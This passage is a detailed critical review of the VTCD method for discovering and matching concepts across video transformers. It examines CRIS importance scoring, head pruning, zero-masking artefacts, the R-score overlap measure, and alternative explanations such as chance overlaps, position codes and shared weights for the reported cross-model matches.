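Averaging the importance rankings of all the concepts in each layer shows how importance varies across the network. In both models, the first two layers matter less than the middle ones. Kowal and colleagues found that importance peaks at layers 6 and 12 in the VideoMAE classifier and clearly at layer 3 in TCOW, whose final layer is the least important. They suggest that a tracker relies mostly on positions and objects, which it represents early, while telling fine-grained actions apart requires the last layers.

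This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Damage at layer 3 passes through nine more layers, which can spread or repair it, while damage at layer 12 goes almost straight to the output. The profiles therefore reflect both a layer's depth and what it represents. Depth alone can't explain both profiles, because the last layer is at a peak in one model and at the bottom in the other.

Averages can also hide important individual concepts. TCOW's average concept importance peaks at layer 3, but its top-ranked concept, which covers the target and its look-alikes, is in layer 5, and the second-ranked, which follows the target, is in layer 9. Kowal and colleagues take this to suggest that TCOW first identifies possible distractors, then uses that information to track the target more accurately. The scores show that masking either concept hurts the output, but they don't test whether layer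 9 uses anything from layer 5. A direct test would mask the layer 5 concept and check whether the layer 9 concept's features start to follow the wrong object.

### Pruning attention heads

CRIS can score whole attention heads as well as concepts. Kowal and colleagues used these scores to shrink the VideoMAE classifier for six classes in which something spills or overflows, such as "Spilling something onto something" and "Pouring something into something until it overflows". They ranked the heads on training videos, removed the lowest-ranked heads without retraining, and measured accuracy on validation videos.

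| Heads removed | Accuracy | Reported computation (billions of operations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

This is stronger evidence than the removal curves because ranking and testing used separate videos, but the experiment lacks a random-pruning control. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that image transformers keep high accuracy with 30 to 50% of their heads or feed-forward units disabled at random. The 37.8% result with half the heads removed may therefore be due more to transformers' general tolerance of pruning than to CRIS.

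The rise to 41.4% is harder to explain by redundancy, since removing redundant components should leave accuracy unchanged. Some heads may be harmful for a given task. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes a search for such "detrimental" heads in CLIP, to improve its image features by disabling them.

But accuracy on chosen classes can also rise because the classifier has become biased towards them. Suppose a network labels 37 of 100 spill videos correctly, and pruning removes heads that mostly provide evidence for other actions. The network may then label 41 correctly, but also mislabel many ordinary pouring videos as "spilling". Testing only on spill videos would show the gain but not the new errors. The removal curves have the same weakness, since a network that assigned every video to the target class would score 100%. VideoMAE's accuracy rose as the researchers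 removed up to 70% of the concepts, starting with the least important. They attribute this to losing concepts that are irrelevant to the class. Losing evidence for competing classes would have the same effect, and measuring the rate of false alarms on videos from other classes would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The savings in computation look too large as well. In a base-sized VideoMAE, the attention heads account for about half of the operations, and nearly all the rest goes to feed-forward blocks that process each token separately. By this count, removing a third of the heads should leave about 151 billion operations, and removing half about 136 billion. The published figures would be right only if the feed-forward blocks shrank in the same proportion.

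### What a mask deletes

CRIS masks randomly chosen sets of concepts, so it works like a randomised experiment. With enough sets, it estimates the average effect of masking one concept while many others are masked too. This effect is causal, but it is the effect of deleting a region, which may contain much more than the concept's name suggests.

In the example of the ball hidden behind a box, the box's tokens may also encode the ball. Masking the "box" concept then removes information about both objects, so we can't tell from the score which one the output depended on.

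How much a mask deletes also depends on whether it applies to one head or to the whole layer. Kowal and colleagues must have masked each head separately, deleting only that head's part of the representation at the covered tokens, although their printed formulas set the layer's whole representation to zero there. Every token belongs to some concept in each of the 12 heads, so if half of the concepts were masked at random under the printed formulas, a token would escape all 12 masks with a probability of one in 4,096. On average, fewer than one of VideoMAE's 1,568 tokens would survive each layer, and accuracy could hardly rise with 70% of the concepts gone.

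They don't specify whether this means the head's keys, its values or its output. If it means the keys, the mask doesn't remove the tokens from the computation. A query multiplied by a key of zeros gives a score of 0, which attention converts into a weight of exp(0) = 1 before scaling the weights to sum to one. The weight of a token that the query had nearly ignored, with a score of −3, would rise from exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 to 1. Masking a concept could then make other tokens draw more information from it.

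A concept's location can also mislead, because attention moves information between tokens. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied sparse autoencoder features from CLIP. One feature, which they named "Despair", was strongest at a patch of bare floor, but a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the image caused it. They checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found that such displaced features were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14% at layer 22. If the same happens in video transformers, an important concept that covers the table might matter because its tokens hold information about the hand.

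CRIS also doesn't correct for a concept's size. Removing a concept with large tubelets deletes more than removing one with small tubelets, so a fair test would compare each concept with random regions of the same size in the same head.

A more selective intervention would remove only the part of each token's features that points towards the concept's centre. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) made a narrower intervention in later video models. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, they suppressed local processing in selected heads and checked that this barely reduced performance on image classification, which shouldn't depend on that processing.

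### Masking outside the training conditions

Removing half of a network's features puts it in a state that never occurred in training, so its errors may come from the damage itself. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed this problem with image classifiers, which can label an oval piece of an image on a plain background as "balloon".

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out patches of photographs given to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The model's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", and changed quickly even when the removed patches were unimportant. They then tested explanations by removing the regions that each one ranked highest. Random explanations changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as real ones, so the test could not be used to distinguish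 them.

Vision transformers did much better in the same study. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed patches, which a convolutional network doesn't allow, and the transformer mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. Removing patches according to real explanations now changed the answers faster than removing them according to random ones. Retraining the transformer on images with missing patches made little difference, which suggests that the gaps hadn't disturbed it much before retraining. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) relies on the same property to remove parts of images.

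This is a partial defence of VTCD. Its models are transformers, and its removal curves differ between the CRIS order and a random order, so the damage can't be just a general reaction to masking. But CRIS sets features to zero inside the network, at every layer, instead of dropping tokens.

That difference can be large. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, studied registers, extra tokens that belong to no part of the image. They replaced the registers after every layer of DINOv3, a self-supervised image model, and measured classification accuracy:

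| Registers in DINOv3 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 62.0% |
| Set to zero | 25.4% |
| Set to their average over many images | 62.1% |
| Replaced by random noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0% |
| Taken from other images | 62.0% |

The rows other than zeroing show that the model needs plausible values in the registers, but not values specific to the image. Zeroing alone makes the registers seem indispensable. Replacing the class token with an average, however, reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as setting it to zero. A replacement test can thus separate tokens whose specific content matters from those that only need plausible values.

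Parodi and colleagues also set four random patch tokens to zero, which lowered performance by at most 1 point in the small models and 2.3 points in the larger ones. This result helps defend VTCD, which masks ordinary tokens of this kind and not registers. But four tokens are very few, and CRIS masks a large share of the features in every layer. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) masked influential tokens in only the first half of the layers of its image models, because masking more layers distorted the output space and made performance collapse too steeply.

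Setting features to zero is also a bigger change for some concepts than for others. Ahmad and colleagues describe the change as a dose, on a scale set by a component's values on two matched inputs that call for opposite answers. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two values, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite input. If the values are 1 and −1, setting the component to zero is a dose of 0 and removes the difference between the inputs. If the values are 3 and 1, zero is a dose of −2, well past a full swap. Two concepts can therefore get different scores because zero is a mild change for one and an extreme change for the other.

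The four models may not be equally sensitive to the damage caused by setting masked features to zero. The self-supervised VideoMAE was trained with most of each clip hidden, while TCOW was trained on complete clips. Replacing the masked features with features from another video would reduce the problem for all four models. Kowal and colleagues don't report such a test, so it is unclear how much their rankings depend on the zeros.

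### Different measures of performance

The main text and the appendix also describe the performance measure D differently. According to the main text, Kowal and colleagues used the overlap between predicted and true masks for TCOW on Kubric, and accuracy on a target class for Something-Something-v2. According to the appendix, they used each model's original training loss for all CRIS rankings except InternVideo's, for which they used the score for how well the video matches the class name.

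Accuracy and loss can rank concepts differently. Suppose masking a concept lowers the probability of the right class from 0.9 to 0.6. The answer is still right, so accuracy doesn't change and this example adds nothing to the concept's importance score. But the usual classification loss, −log(probability), rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Because loss rises as performance gets worse, using it in CRIS requires reversing the formula's sign. Otherwise, the most important concepts would have the lowest scores.

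VideoMAE is self-supervised and has no classifier, so class accuracy can't be used to measure a concept's importance. Using its training loss, the error in reconstructing hidden pixels, could favour concepts that cover large or detailed surfaces, even if they have nothing to do with the action. A hand concept could then be important in a classifier because it helps to identify "dropping", and in VideoMAE because skin and sleeves are hard to reconstruct.

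The importance measure is least clear for TCOW. The model doesn't classify actions, so class accuracy wasn't available, and it had only hand-drawn starting masks on Something-Something-v2, so overlap with true masks couldn't be measured over the whole clip. Kowal and colleagues may have compared its output with concepts masked to its normal output, but they don't say so. They searched for shared concepts on these videos using only each model's top-ranked concepts, so the choice of TCOW concepts depends on an unspecified measure.

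## How are concepts matched across models, and what was found?

After CRIS ranks each model's concepts, VTCD searches for highly ranked concepts that cover the same parts of the same videos in several models. Kowal and colleagues call these Rosetta concepts. They took the idea and the name from *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), which worked on still images.

### Matching neurons in image models

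Dravid and colleagues used eight networks, five that analyze images and three that generate them. The five were variously trained with class labels, captions, or no labels. A neuron here is one channel of a layer, and for each image it produces a map with one activation value per position.

To compare two neurons from different networks, they fed both networks the same images, stretched the smaller map to the size of the larger one, and calculated the correlation

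r = Σ (a_ix − ā)(b_ix − b̄) / √( Σ (a_ix − ā)² · Σ (b_ix − b̄)² )

Here a_ix is the first neuron's activation at position x in image i, ā is its average over all images and positions, and b_ix and b̄ are the same quantities for the second neuron. The correlation is 1 if the two maps rise and fall together, even if one neuron's values are ten times larger, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Every neuron has a best match in the other network, however poor, so the method kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. For example, a neuron for a rare texture might correlate best with a "dog's nose" neuron in another network. But the nose neuron will usually have at least five better matches in the first network, so the pair is discarded.

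An image generator can't take a picture as input, so Dravid and colleagues had a generator make 1,600 images, recorded its activations as it made them, and fed the images to the other networks. Each set of matches consists of one generator neuron and the neurons that pair with it in the other networks, so the largest possible set covers six of the eight networks. The neurons paired with the generator's neuron don't need to match one another. Two of them could each have a correlation of 0.7 with it and be uncorrelated with each other.

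About 50 concepts typically emerged per dataset, including heads, hands, shirts, contours and shading. Matched neurons were often at different depths in different models. The colour red, for example, was in the first layer of one transformer and the second layer of another. A different concept was in the ninth layer of one and the twelfth layer of another.

They also put the matches to use. Given a photograph, they searched for the generator input that would reproduce it, and got a closer reproduction when they also required the generator's neurons to agree with their partners in the other networks. On 5,000 photographs, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. This suggests that matched neurons carry some of the same usable information. But Dravid and colleagues warn that correlation can mislead. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, two matched "tongue" neurons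 were active where the tongue would normally be. They may have responded to the surroundings in which tongues usually appear. (In 2026, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to much larger models.)

### What VTCD changes

| | *Rosetta Neurons* | VTCD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it matches | Single neurons | Clusters of tubelets, each from one attention head |
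| Inputs | Generated images | Real videos |
| Similarity | Correlation of activation maps | Overlap of support masks |
| Rule for a match | Each neuron is among the other's five closest | Overlap above a fixed threshold |
| Importance to the output | Not considered | Only the top 15% of concepts in each model |
| Several matches for the same thing | Merged | No merging reported |

Kowal and colleagues used concepts instead of neurons because a network can spread information over many neurons without any single one representing it. A VTCD concept uses all the numbers in a head's keys. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares such distributed features in another way, by training one dictionary on several models together.

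Replacing correlation with overlap loses some detail, because a support mask doesn't show how strongly a neuron responds at each position, as an activation map does. Overlap also doesn't adjust for size as correlation does, so large masks can overlap a good deal by chance. Two unrelated masks that each cover half of a video have a correlation of about zero but an overlap of about a third.

VTCD also has no equivalent of the reproduction test, since Kowal and colleagues didn't use a concept from one model to predict or control anything in another.

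### The overlap score

The R-score of four concepts, one from each model, is the number of tokens that all four masks cover, divided by the number that at least one covers:

R = |B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ B₃ ∩ B₄| / |B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ B₃ ∪ B₄|

B₁ to B₄ are the support masks. For two or three models, the formula simply has fewer masks.

Suppose each of the four masks covers 100 tokens, and all four share the same 45 tokens but overlap nowhere else. Each mask then has 55 tokens of its own.

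| Masks compared | Covered by all | Covered by any | R-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 45 | 45 + 2 × 55 = 155 | 0.29 |
| Three | 45 | 45 + 3 × 55 = 210 | 0.21 |
| Four | 45 | 45 + 4 × 55 = 265 | 0.17 |

The score falls as models are added, even though the agreement between any two masks stays the same. A score of 0.17 for four models therefore reflects more agreement than 0.17 would for two masks, the usual comparison in computer vision. Still, more than half of each mask in this example lies outside the region that all four share.

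The same score can come from very different masks. Suppose three models have a concept that covers 44 tokens, all on a ball, and the fourth has a concept that covers 260 tokens across the ball, the hand and part of the table. The score is 44/260, which is also 0.17, but the name "ball" would fit only the first three masks.

The R-score may also miss real matches for small objects, because it can be low even when four models agree well. For example, an object might cover a square of four by four tokens at each time step. If all four masks have the right size and shape, but one is a token too far left, one too far right, one too high and one too low, all four overlap on only 4 of the 32 tokens they cover together. The score is then 0.125, which is too low to count as a match in VTCD, even though no mask is more than 16 pixels off.

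The R-score also fails to match concepts of the same kind that cover different parts of the frame. The third most important concept in TCOW covers the top left of the frame throughout the video, and the third in the VideoMAE classifier covers the centre. Kowal and colleagues write that the two capture "similar information", as both mark a fixed position. But on the same video, two such masks would hardly overlap, so their R-score would be close to zero.

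Kowal and colleagues call the score a mean overlap, but their formula is a single ratio with nothing to average. It is unclear whether they pool the tokens of all the videos or calculate the ratio for each video and then average. Pooling gives more weight to videos in which the concept covers more tokens. For example, if two masks share 100 of the 200 tokens they cover in one video and none of the 20 they cover in another, pooling gives 100/220, or 0.45, and averaging gives 0.25.

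### From pairs to four-model sets

Comparing every combination of concepts across models is slow. If each of a model's 144 heads had five concepts, the model would have 720, and four such models would have about 269 billion four-way combinations. Kowal and colleagues reduce the number of combinations in two ways.

They first keep only the most important 15% of each model's concepts. In this example, that leaves 108 concepts per model and 136 million combinations. Because the cutoff is relative, each model contributes 15% of its concepts regardless of how much they affect its output.

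They then build the sets in stages. The first stage scores all pairs of concepts from different models, about 70,000 in the example, and drops every concept whose pairs all score below 0.15. The second stage forms sets of three from the remaining concepts and applies the same threshold, and the third stage does the same for sets of four.

This saves computation without losing any four-model match. Removing a mask from a set can't lower the score, because it never shrinks the region that all the masks share or enlarges the region they cover together. So if four concepts score above 0.15 together, every pair and triple among them does too, and no stage will drop them. Concepts that pass in pairs can still fail in triples. For example, if four masks of 100 tokens each shared the same 30 tokens and no others, the pairs would pass at 0.18, but the triples would fail at 0.125.

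The importance filter affects the result because it would miss a concept that two models share but that ranks in the top 15% in only one of them. It also keeps more concepts from some layers than from others. If TCOW's last layer ranks as low in importance on real footage as it did on Kubric, few of that layer's concepts were available for matching.

### Forty matches

Kowal and colleagues searched for shared concepts in two action classes of Something-Something-v2, "rolling something across a flat surface" and "dropping something behind something", which they chose because both involve motion. They found 40 sets of four concepts, one from each model. These sets had an average R-score of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets of four.

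They take the difference between these averages to indicate "the significance of the selected matches". But the selection itself guarantees a large difference. Only sets that scored above 15% counted as matches, so their average had to exceed 15% whatever the masks represent. The 0.6% average shows that such overlaps are uncommon among all combinations, but not how many would pass the threshold if the models had nothing relevant in common. Estimating that would require a comparison with, for example, untrained networks.

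Most of the matches can't be far above the 15% threshold, because the average is 17.1%. At most five of the 40 sets can score 30% or more, and at most two can reach 50%. A few sets may agree closely, but the typical match resembles the example with 45 shared tokens.

The 40 sets may also represent far fewer than 40 different concepts. Several heads in a model often capture the same thing, and VTCD lists their concepts separately. If five heads in one model and two in each of the other three had a concept covering the rolling ball, these 11 concepts alone could form 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 sets. Dravid and colleagues merged such duplicates before counting. Kowal and colleagues don't report doing so or give the number of distinct concepts among the 40 sets.

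The project page, *VTCD*, gives the layers for four of the sets, all from the rolling class:

| What the concept covers | TCOW | VideoMAE classifier | Self-supervised VideoMAE | InternVideo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A position in the frame | Layer 3 | Layer 3 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| A position in the frame | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 |
| An object | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 10 |
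| An object | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 10 |

Within each model, the position concepts are in earlier layers than the object concepts. Depths vary more between models. For example, TCOW has an object concept in layer 4, while InternVideo has a position concept in layer 7. The matching doesn't require concepts to be at similar depths, so a set of matched concepts doesn't imply that the models compute the concept in the same number of steps or in the same way.

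### What the concepts cover at different depths

The description of the layers began with TCOW alone. On one Kubric video, *VTCD* lists a fixed position in layer 3, collisions between objects in layer 7, a container with the object inside it in layer 10, and the tracked object, including while it is hidden, in layer 12. Kowal and colleagues then examined the concepts shared by two, three or four models to see whether the others followed a similar order. They illustrate the result with six concepts:

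| Depth | Examples | Models with such concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early layers | A part of the frame; a stretch of time | All four |
| Middle layers | A rolling object | All four |
| Middle layers | Hands | All except TCOW |
| Deep layers | A container before something drops into it | Three |
| Deep layers | A hand and the object it holds, until the drop | Two |

In the early layers, concepts divide the video into connected blocks of space and time, mostly regardless of what the video shows. Kowal and colleagues suggest that later layers use these blocks as a frame of reference. The blocks are consistent with earlier findings that image transformers encode position in their early layers. This is the least surprising match across models, because every token includes a position code.

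In the middle layers of all four models, they found concepts that follow individual objects. Three of the models were not trained to outline objects, so the authors conclude that object concepts emerge naturally in video transformers. They also tested how well such concepts outline objects in hand-labelled videos, but only for each model separately, not for the matched sets.

TCOW, which was trained on synthetic videos without people, is the only model with no hand concept in its top 15%. This is mild evidence for the method, because TCOW processed the same clips as the other models and should also have had a hand concept if any visible, moving thing could produce a match. But the object in TCOW's starting mask was usually not the hand, so it may have a hand concept that fell outside the top 15% because hands mattered little to its output.

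Kowal and colleagues take the presence of hands in the other three models as confirmation that hands are important for recognising actions. This interpretation fits the classifier best, since hands may rank highly in the self-supervised VideoMAE only because they are hard to reconstruct.

The deep layers are reported to contain concepts that depend on what happens in the video. A clear example comes from the VideoMAE classifier and the class "dropping something into something". The most important concept for this class, in layer 11, covers the object until someone drops it, and then both the object and the container. The second most important, in layer 8, covers only the container, in the shape of a ring around the object. Together, these concepts could help distinguish dropping something *into* a box from dropping it *behind* one.

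InternVideo is the exception in these layers, which the authors attribute to its training mainly on still images. They were surprised to find event concepts in the self-supervised VideoMAE, which had never been trained on the relation between objects and containers. They ask whether large-scale training on video could lead to models of everyday physics.

The two models that follow a held object until the drop are presumably the two VideoMAEs, since TCOW has no hand concept and InternVideo is the exception for events. Their match may therefore reflect only the weights they probably share. The container concept is better supported, because its three models presumably include TCOW, which was trained differently. However, neither of the two classes in the search involves dropping anything into a container. Either the example comes from other videos, or the "container" is the object that something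 falls behind.

Every four-model set includes TCOW and InternVideo, so none of the 40 four-model matches can be a hand concept. They also can't include the deep-layer examples, which appear in only two or three models. The four sets on the project page show only positions and objects. The evidence for shared event concepts comes from sets of two and three models, and Kowal and colleagues don't report how many such sets they found or how they scored.

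Evidence for shared concepts about hidden objects is even weaker. Kowal and colleagues mention reasoning about occlusion as an example of what the deep layers capture. But the two deep-layer examples are a container before the object is dropped and an object still in the hand, and the object is normally visible at both points. The clearest concept of a hidden object is in layer 12 of TCOW, a model explicitly trained to follow objects out of sight.

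### Counts and visual judgments

The numerical evidence for shared concepts consists of the 40 sets and the two average scores. The interpretation of the concepts, including their names, the order from positions to objects to events, and the exceptions, comes entirely from looking at masks laid over sample videos. The authors say they examined all the shared sets this way, but they don't say how many fell into each category or where "early" layers end and "middle" layers begin.

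Visual judgment is reasonable for a first look, and some of these masks are probably easy to name, but a mask can fit several names. If a box stays in the centre of the frame throughout a clip, a concept for the box and a concept for the centre of the frame produce the same mask. Only videos with the box elsewhere can distinguish the two, and people tend to centre the box when they film themselves dropping things into it.

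More systematic checks were available. An odd-one-out test like the one Ghorbani and colleagues ran could show whether people who don't know the expected answer group the video concepts as the authors did. A simpler check would be to measure how far each mask moves during a video and plot this against the layer, which would show how consistently concepts that stay in place give way to concepts that move.

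### The conclusion the authors draw

Kowal and colleagues write that one of the matched sets of concepts, which follows an object in the late layers, "demonstrates that universal representations indeed exist between all four models". In the abstract, they make the broader claim that some of the spatiotemporal reasoning mechanisms they found are universal in video transformers in general.

The strongest claim that concepts are shared across models is in the first author's dissertation, *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time* (Kowal, 2025). Kowal repeats the 2024 results without new matching experiments and concludes that video transformers have "universal processing patterns": positions in early layers, objects in middle layers, and objects in their spatiotemporal context in deeper layers. Kowal also calls these concepts robust. In the same chapter, Kowal calls for "robust causal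 validation" of results from a later method that traces how concepts in image models combine across layers, but does not ask for it for the shared video concepts.

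## Could the matches arise without a shared mechanism?

The 40 matches across all four models could have arisen without a shared mechanism in at least four ways. The search may have picked out chance overlaps from a huge number of combinations. The clustering may impose similar shapes on every model. The models processed the same videos, in which some objects stand out regardless of the features a model uses. Some of the models also probably started from the same weights.

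### How many matches would luck produce?

Kowal and colleagues kept only sets that scored above 15%, so whether chance could explain the matches depends on how many sets would pass if the masks were unrelated. In the earlier example, with 108 concepts per model and 136 million sets of four, forty matches would mean that one set in 3.4 million passed.

How easily unrelated masks pass depends on their size. If four masks each cover a share *p* of the tokens, and their locations have nothing to do with one another, they all overlap on p⁴ of the tokens and together cover 1 − (1 − p)⁴. Their R-score should be about

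R = p⁴ / (1 − (1 − p)⁴)

| Share of the tokens each mask covers | R-score of four unrelated masks |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 6.7% |
| 62% | 15% |
| 80% | 41% |

The published average over all possible sets is 0.6%, which is what unrelated masks would give if each covered a quarter of the tokens. Masks of this size or smaller would almost never pass by chance. The 30 videos have 18 tubelets each, or 540 in total, so a mask that covers 20% of the tokens has about 108 tubelets. Four such masks would share about one tubelet by chance, but they would need to share at least 17 to score 15%. Even if every concept were a single tubelet picked at random, all 136 million sets together would produce about one chance match.

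Large masks could also produce matches between unrelated models. A head with only two or three concepts could easily have one that covers most of the background, and four such masks from different models would overlap enough to count as a match. The importance filter may favour large masks, because CRIS doesn't correct for size. Kowal and colleagues don't report how large the matched masks are.

Duplicates make the count harder to interpret. Since 11 concepts can form 40 sets, one coincidence between large masks could produce dozens of matches. A control would therefore produce no chance matches in most repetitions and many in a few. Researchers would learn little from a single repetition unless they merged the duplicates first.

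### Grids of position

Small masks are unlikely to match by chance, so something must line them up. In the early layers, the position code is the obvious candidate. VideoMAE's public implementation gives each token a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values. TimeSformer, on which TCOW is built, and CLIP, from which InternVideo started, both learn a vector for each place in the frame. The numbers differ between models, but neighbouring places tend to have similar codes in all of them, and SLIC uses only the distances between keys.

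Leaving aside a rescaling step, the key of token *i* in the first layer of a VideoMAE is

k_i = W (e_i + p_i) = W e_i + W p_i

Here e_i comes from the pixels, p_i is the position code and W is the head's key matrix. If the position term varies more across the clip than the pixel term, tokens have similar keys mainly because they are close together, and SLIC cuts the clip into compact blocks. Because the same happens in every video, the factorisation groups the top-left blocks from different videos, producing a concept for a fixed part of the frame.

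Two models can match on such concepts even if their blocks differ. On VideoMAE's token grid, SLIC starts with three centres along each side of the frame, so a block fills about a ninth of it. Van Hoorick and colleagues trained TCOW on 30 frames of 240 by 320 pixels, with a separate set of tokens for each frame. On that grid, a request for 12 segments gives two centres along each side, and a block fills about a quarter. If the blocks last for the whole clip and both models cover the same frame area, the overlaps are:

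| VideoMAE's block | TCOW's block | Covered by both | Covered by either | R-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-left ninth | Top-left quarter | 1/9 | 1/4 | 0.44 |
| Top-centre ninth | Top-left quarter | 1/18 | 11/36 | 0.18 |
| Centre ninth | Top-left quarter | 1/36 | 1/3 | 0.08 |

Two of the three pass the threshold. Suppose, for example, that both VideoMAEs and InternVideo have ninths, TCOW has quarters, and ten of the 108 concepts in each model are blocks at random places. Taking one block from each model gives 10,000 possible sets of four. The three ninths coincide in one set out of 81, and a random quarter then passes a third of the time, so about 41 sets would match.

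This shows only that position could produce the whole count. The 41 sets would average 27%, and a third of them would score 44%, but the published average is 17.1%, so the real matches cannot have these scores. Blocks with ragged edges would score lower, and fewer of them would pass.

Matches on position may require no learning. In an untrained network W is random, and a random matrix that turns 768 numbers into 64 typically preserves the distances between tokens to within about 10%. Both the position codes and the blocks would therefore survive this step.

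But a fixed block can't follow an object that crosses the frame. Suppose a ball covers 5% of the frame and rolls from one side to the other, spending a third of the clip in the centre ninth. The R-score between its mask and a mask of the centre ninth would be 0.12, too low to match. If the ball stayed within the centre ninth, the score would be 0.45. Object matches are therefore more convincing in the class "rolling something across a flat surface" than in "dropping something behind something", where people tend to keep the action in the middle. Both object matches listed on the project page come from the rolling class.

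### Objects that stand out

The shared videos are a more plausible cause of these matches than position. A red ball on a grey table differs from the table in its pixels, and a video transformer starts by applying a linear map to those pixels. Any features that roughly preserve the differences will separate the ball's tokens from the table's. Four models could then produce overlapping masks just because the clip has one obvious object.

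TCOW also receives the object's outline, as a mask that Van Hoorick and colleagues add to the video as a fourth channel next to red, green and blue. The channel is zero in every frame after the first. In the first frame, the mask shifts the tokens inside it in a common direction, even if the model's weights are random. TCOW's attention alternates between tokens at the same place in different frames and tokens within one frame, so this signal can spread to later frames. Kowal and colleagues drew the mask around the most salient object, which is also the object most likely to stand out in the other three models. Some of the agreement between TCOW and the other models may therefore come from their choice of which object to mask.

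Contrast alone doesn't as easily explain, though, how a concept groups tubelets from different videos. The people who filmed the clips used whatever objects they had. Clustering by colour might separate a red ball from the table in one video and a silver tin from the floor in another, but it would group the ball with a red sleeve, not with the tin. For a single concept to cover the rolling object in most of the 30 videos, the keys must reflect something the ball and the tin have in common, such as movement. The lack of a hand concept in TCOW's top 15% is also mild evidence against the simplest version of the contrast explanation.

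Training data can also produce agreement. Networks trained on footage of separate, moving objects may all learn to represent objects because doing so reduces their error. The models would then have learned similar information, though perhaps by different computations. Running the method on untrained networks would help distinguish this from agreement caused by the test clips themselves, since untrained networks receive the same clips but have learned nothing.

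Hidden objects would be another good test, because a ball behind a box produces no contrast in the pixels. None of the four-model sets on the project page shows a hidden object.

### Four models, three origins

The two VideoMAEs probably share their self-supervised weights. When Tong and colleagues trained their classifier from such weights, they set each layer's learning rate to 0.75 times that of the layer above, so the first of the 12 layers learned at about 4% (0.75¹¹) of the last layer's rate. They trained the classifier for 40 passes through the data, compared with 800 for the self-supervised stage.

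If the two VideoMAEs are the two stages of one such run, their early layers are probably very similar. A position concept in layer 3 of both could then be nearly the same concept counted twice. Both models were also trained on the dataset that the search videos came from.

The published sets don't look like simple copies, because the two VideoMAE concepts are in the same layer in only one of the four sets on the project page. But the search accepts any combination above the threshold, so copied pairs may also appear in sets the page doesn't list.

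According to their papers, the other two models started from different weights, both learned from still images. TCOW started from an image transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and InternVideo's video-text encoder started from CLIP. Wang and colleagues set the encoder's extra parameters so that its output was initially identical to CLIP's, which they found essential for good performance on tasks without further training.

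That leaves three origins for the four models, and the evidence for each kind of concept depends on how many of them it covers:

| Concept | Models | Separate origins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A part of the frame | All four | 3 |
| A rolling object | All four | 3 |
| Hands | All except TCOW | 2 |
| A container before something drops into it | Presumably TCOW and both VideoMAEs | 2 |
| A hand and the object it holds, until the drop | Presumably both VideoMAEs | 1 |

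Inherited weights can't explain a match that includes TCOW, InternVideo and a VideoMAE, but they could fully explain the one in the last row.

The models are also all transformers, and two transformers may produce similar regions whatever their training. But their attention differs in one important way. Van Hoorick and colleagues blocked TCOW's tokens from attending to later frames so that the model could run on live video, while VideoMAE's tokens can attend to the whole clip.

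A VideoMAE can mark a box as a container early in the clip because later frames show something dropping into it. TCOW can't use later frames, so it must rely on cues that are already available, such as the shape of the box or an object above it. The two models could therefore produce identical masks for the container concept through different steps.

### Neurons in untrained networks

Researchers have controlled for several of these explanations in other kinds of network. Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied how shared neurons change with scale by comparing neurons in the feed-forward blocks of separately trained models. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated counterpart. They compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens of text, and compared image generators with three families of image-analysis models on 50,000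 generated pictures.

The number of matches followed a power law:

matches = c · x^α

Here x is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many neurons, there were three to five times as many matches, so the shared neurons made up a smaller fraction of the total.

Dravid and colleagues then repeated the matching on untrained networks of each size, with three random starts, because larger networks offer more pairs to choose from and selection alone might have produced the increase. They found few matches and no consistent growth with size. They also compared trained networks after shuffling the token positions of one. This kept each neuron's distribution of activations but paired unrelated inputs. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number again didn't follow the power law.

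These controls are good evidence that trained image and language models respond to their inputs in similar ways because of what they have learned. Dravid and colleagues also showed that a matched neuron can carry specific information. They used one that responds to JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. Its selection scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A JavaScript neuron without a match scored 0.09, close to the 0.06 of a random selection. Because this test compares only two neurons, it illustrates what a shared neuron can do but doesn't measure how a typical one performs.

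Even so, the study doesn't establish that the networks share computations, and its explanation of the power law doesn't require them to. Dravid and colleagues propose that each of a network's most useful features has its own neuron, while the rest are mixed together in ways that vary between networks. If the usefulness of the feature ranked *r* falls as r^(−β), the number of features with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. This explanation requires networks trained on similar data to represent the same features, but they can compute those features differently. Dravid and colleagues also warn against treating matched neurons as a complete map of what networks share.

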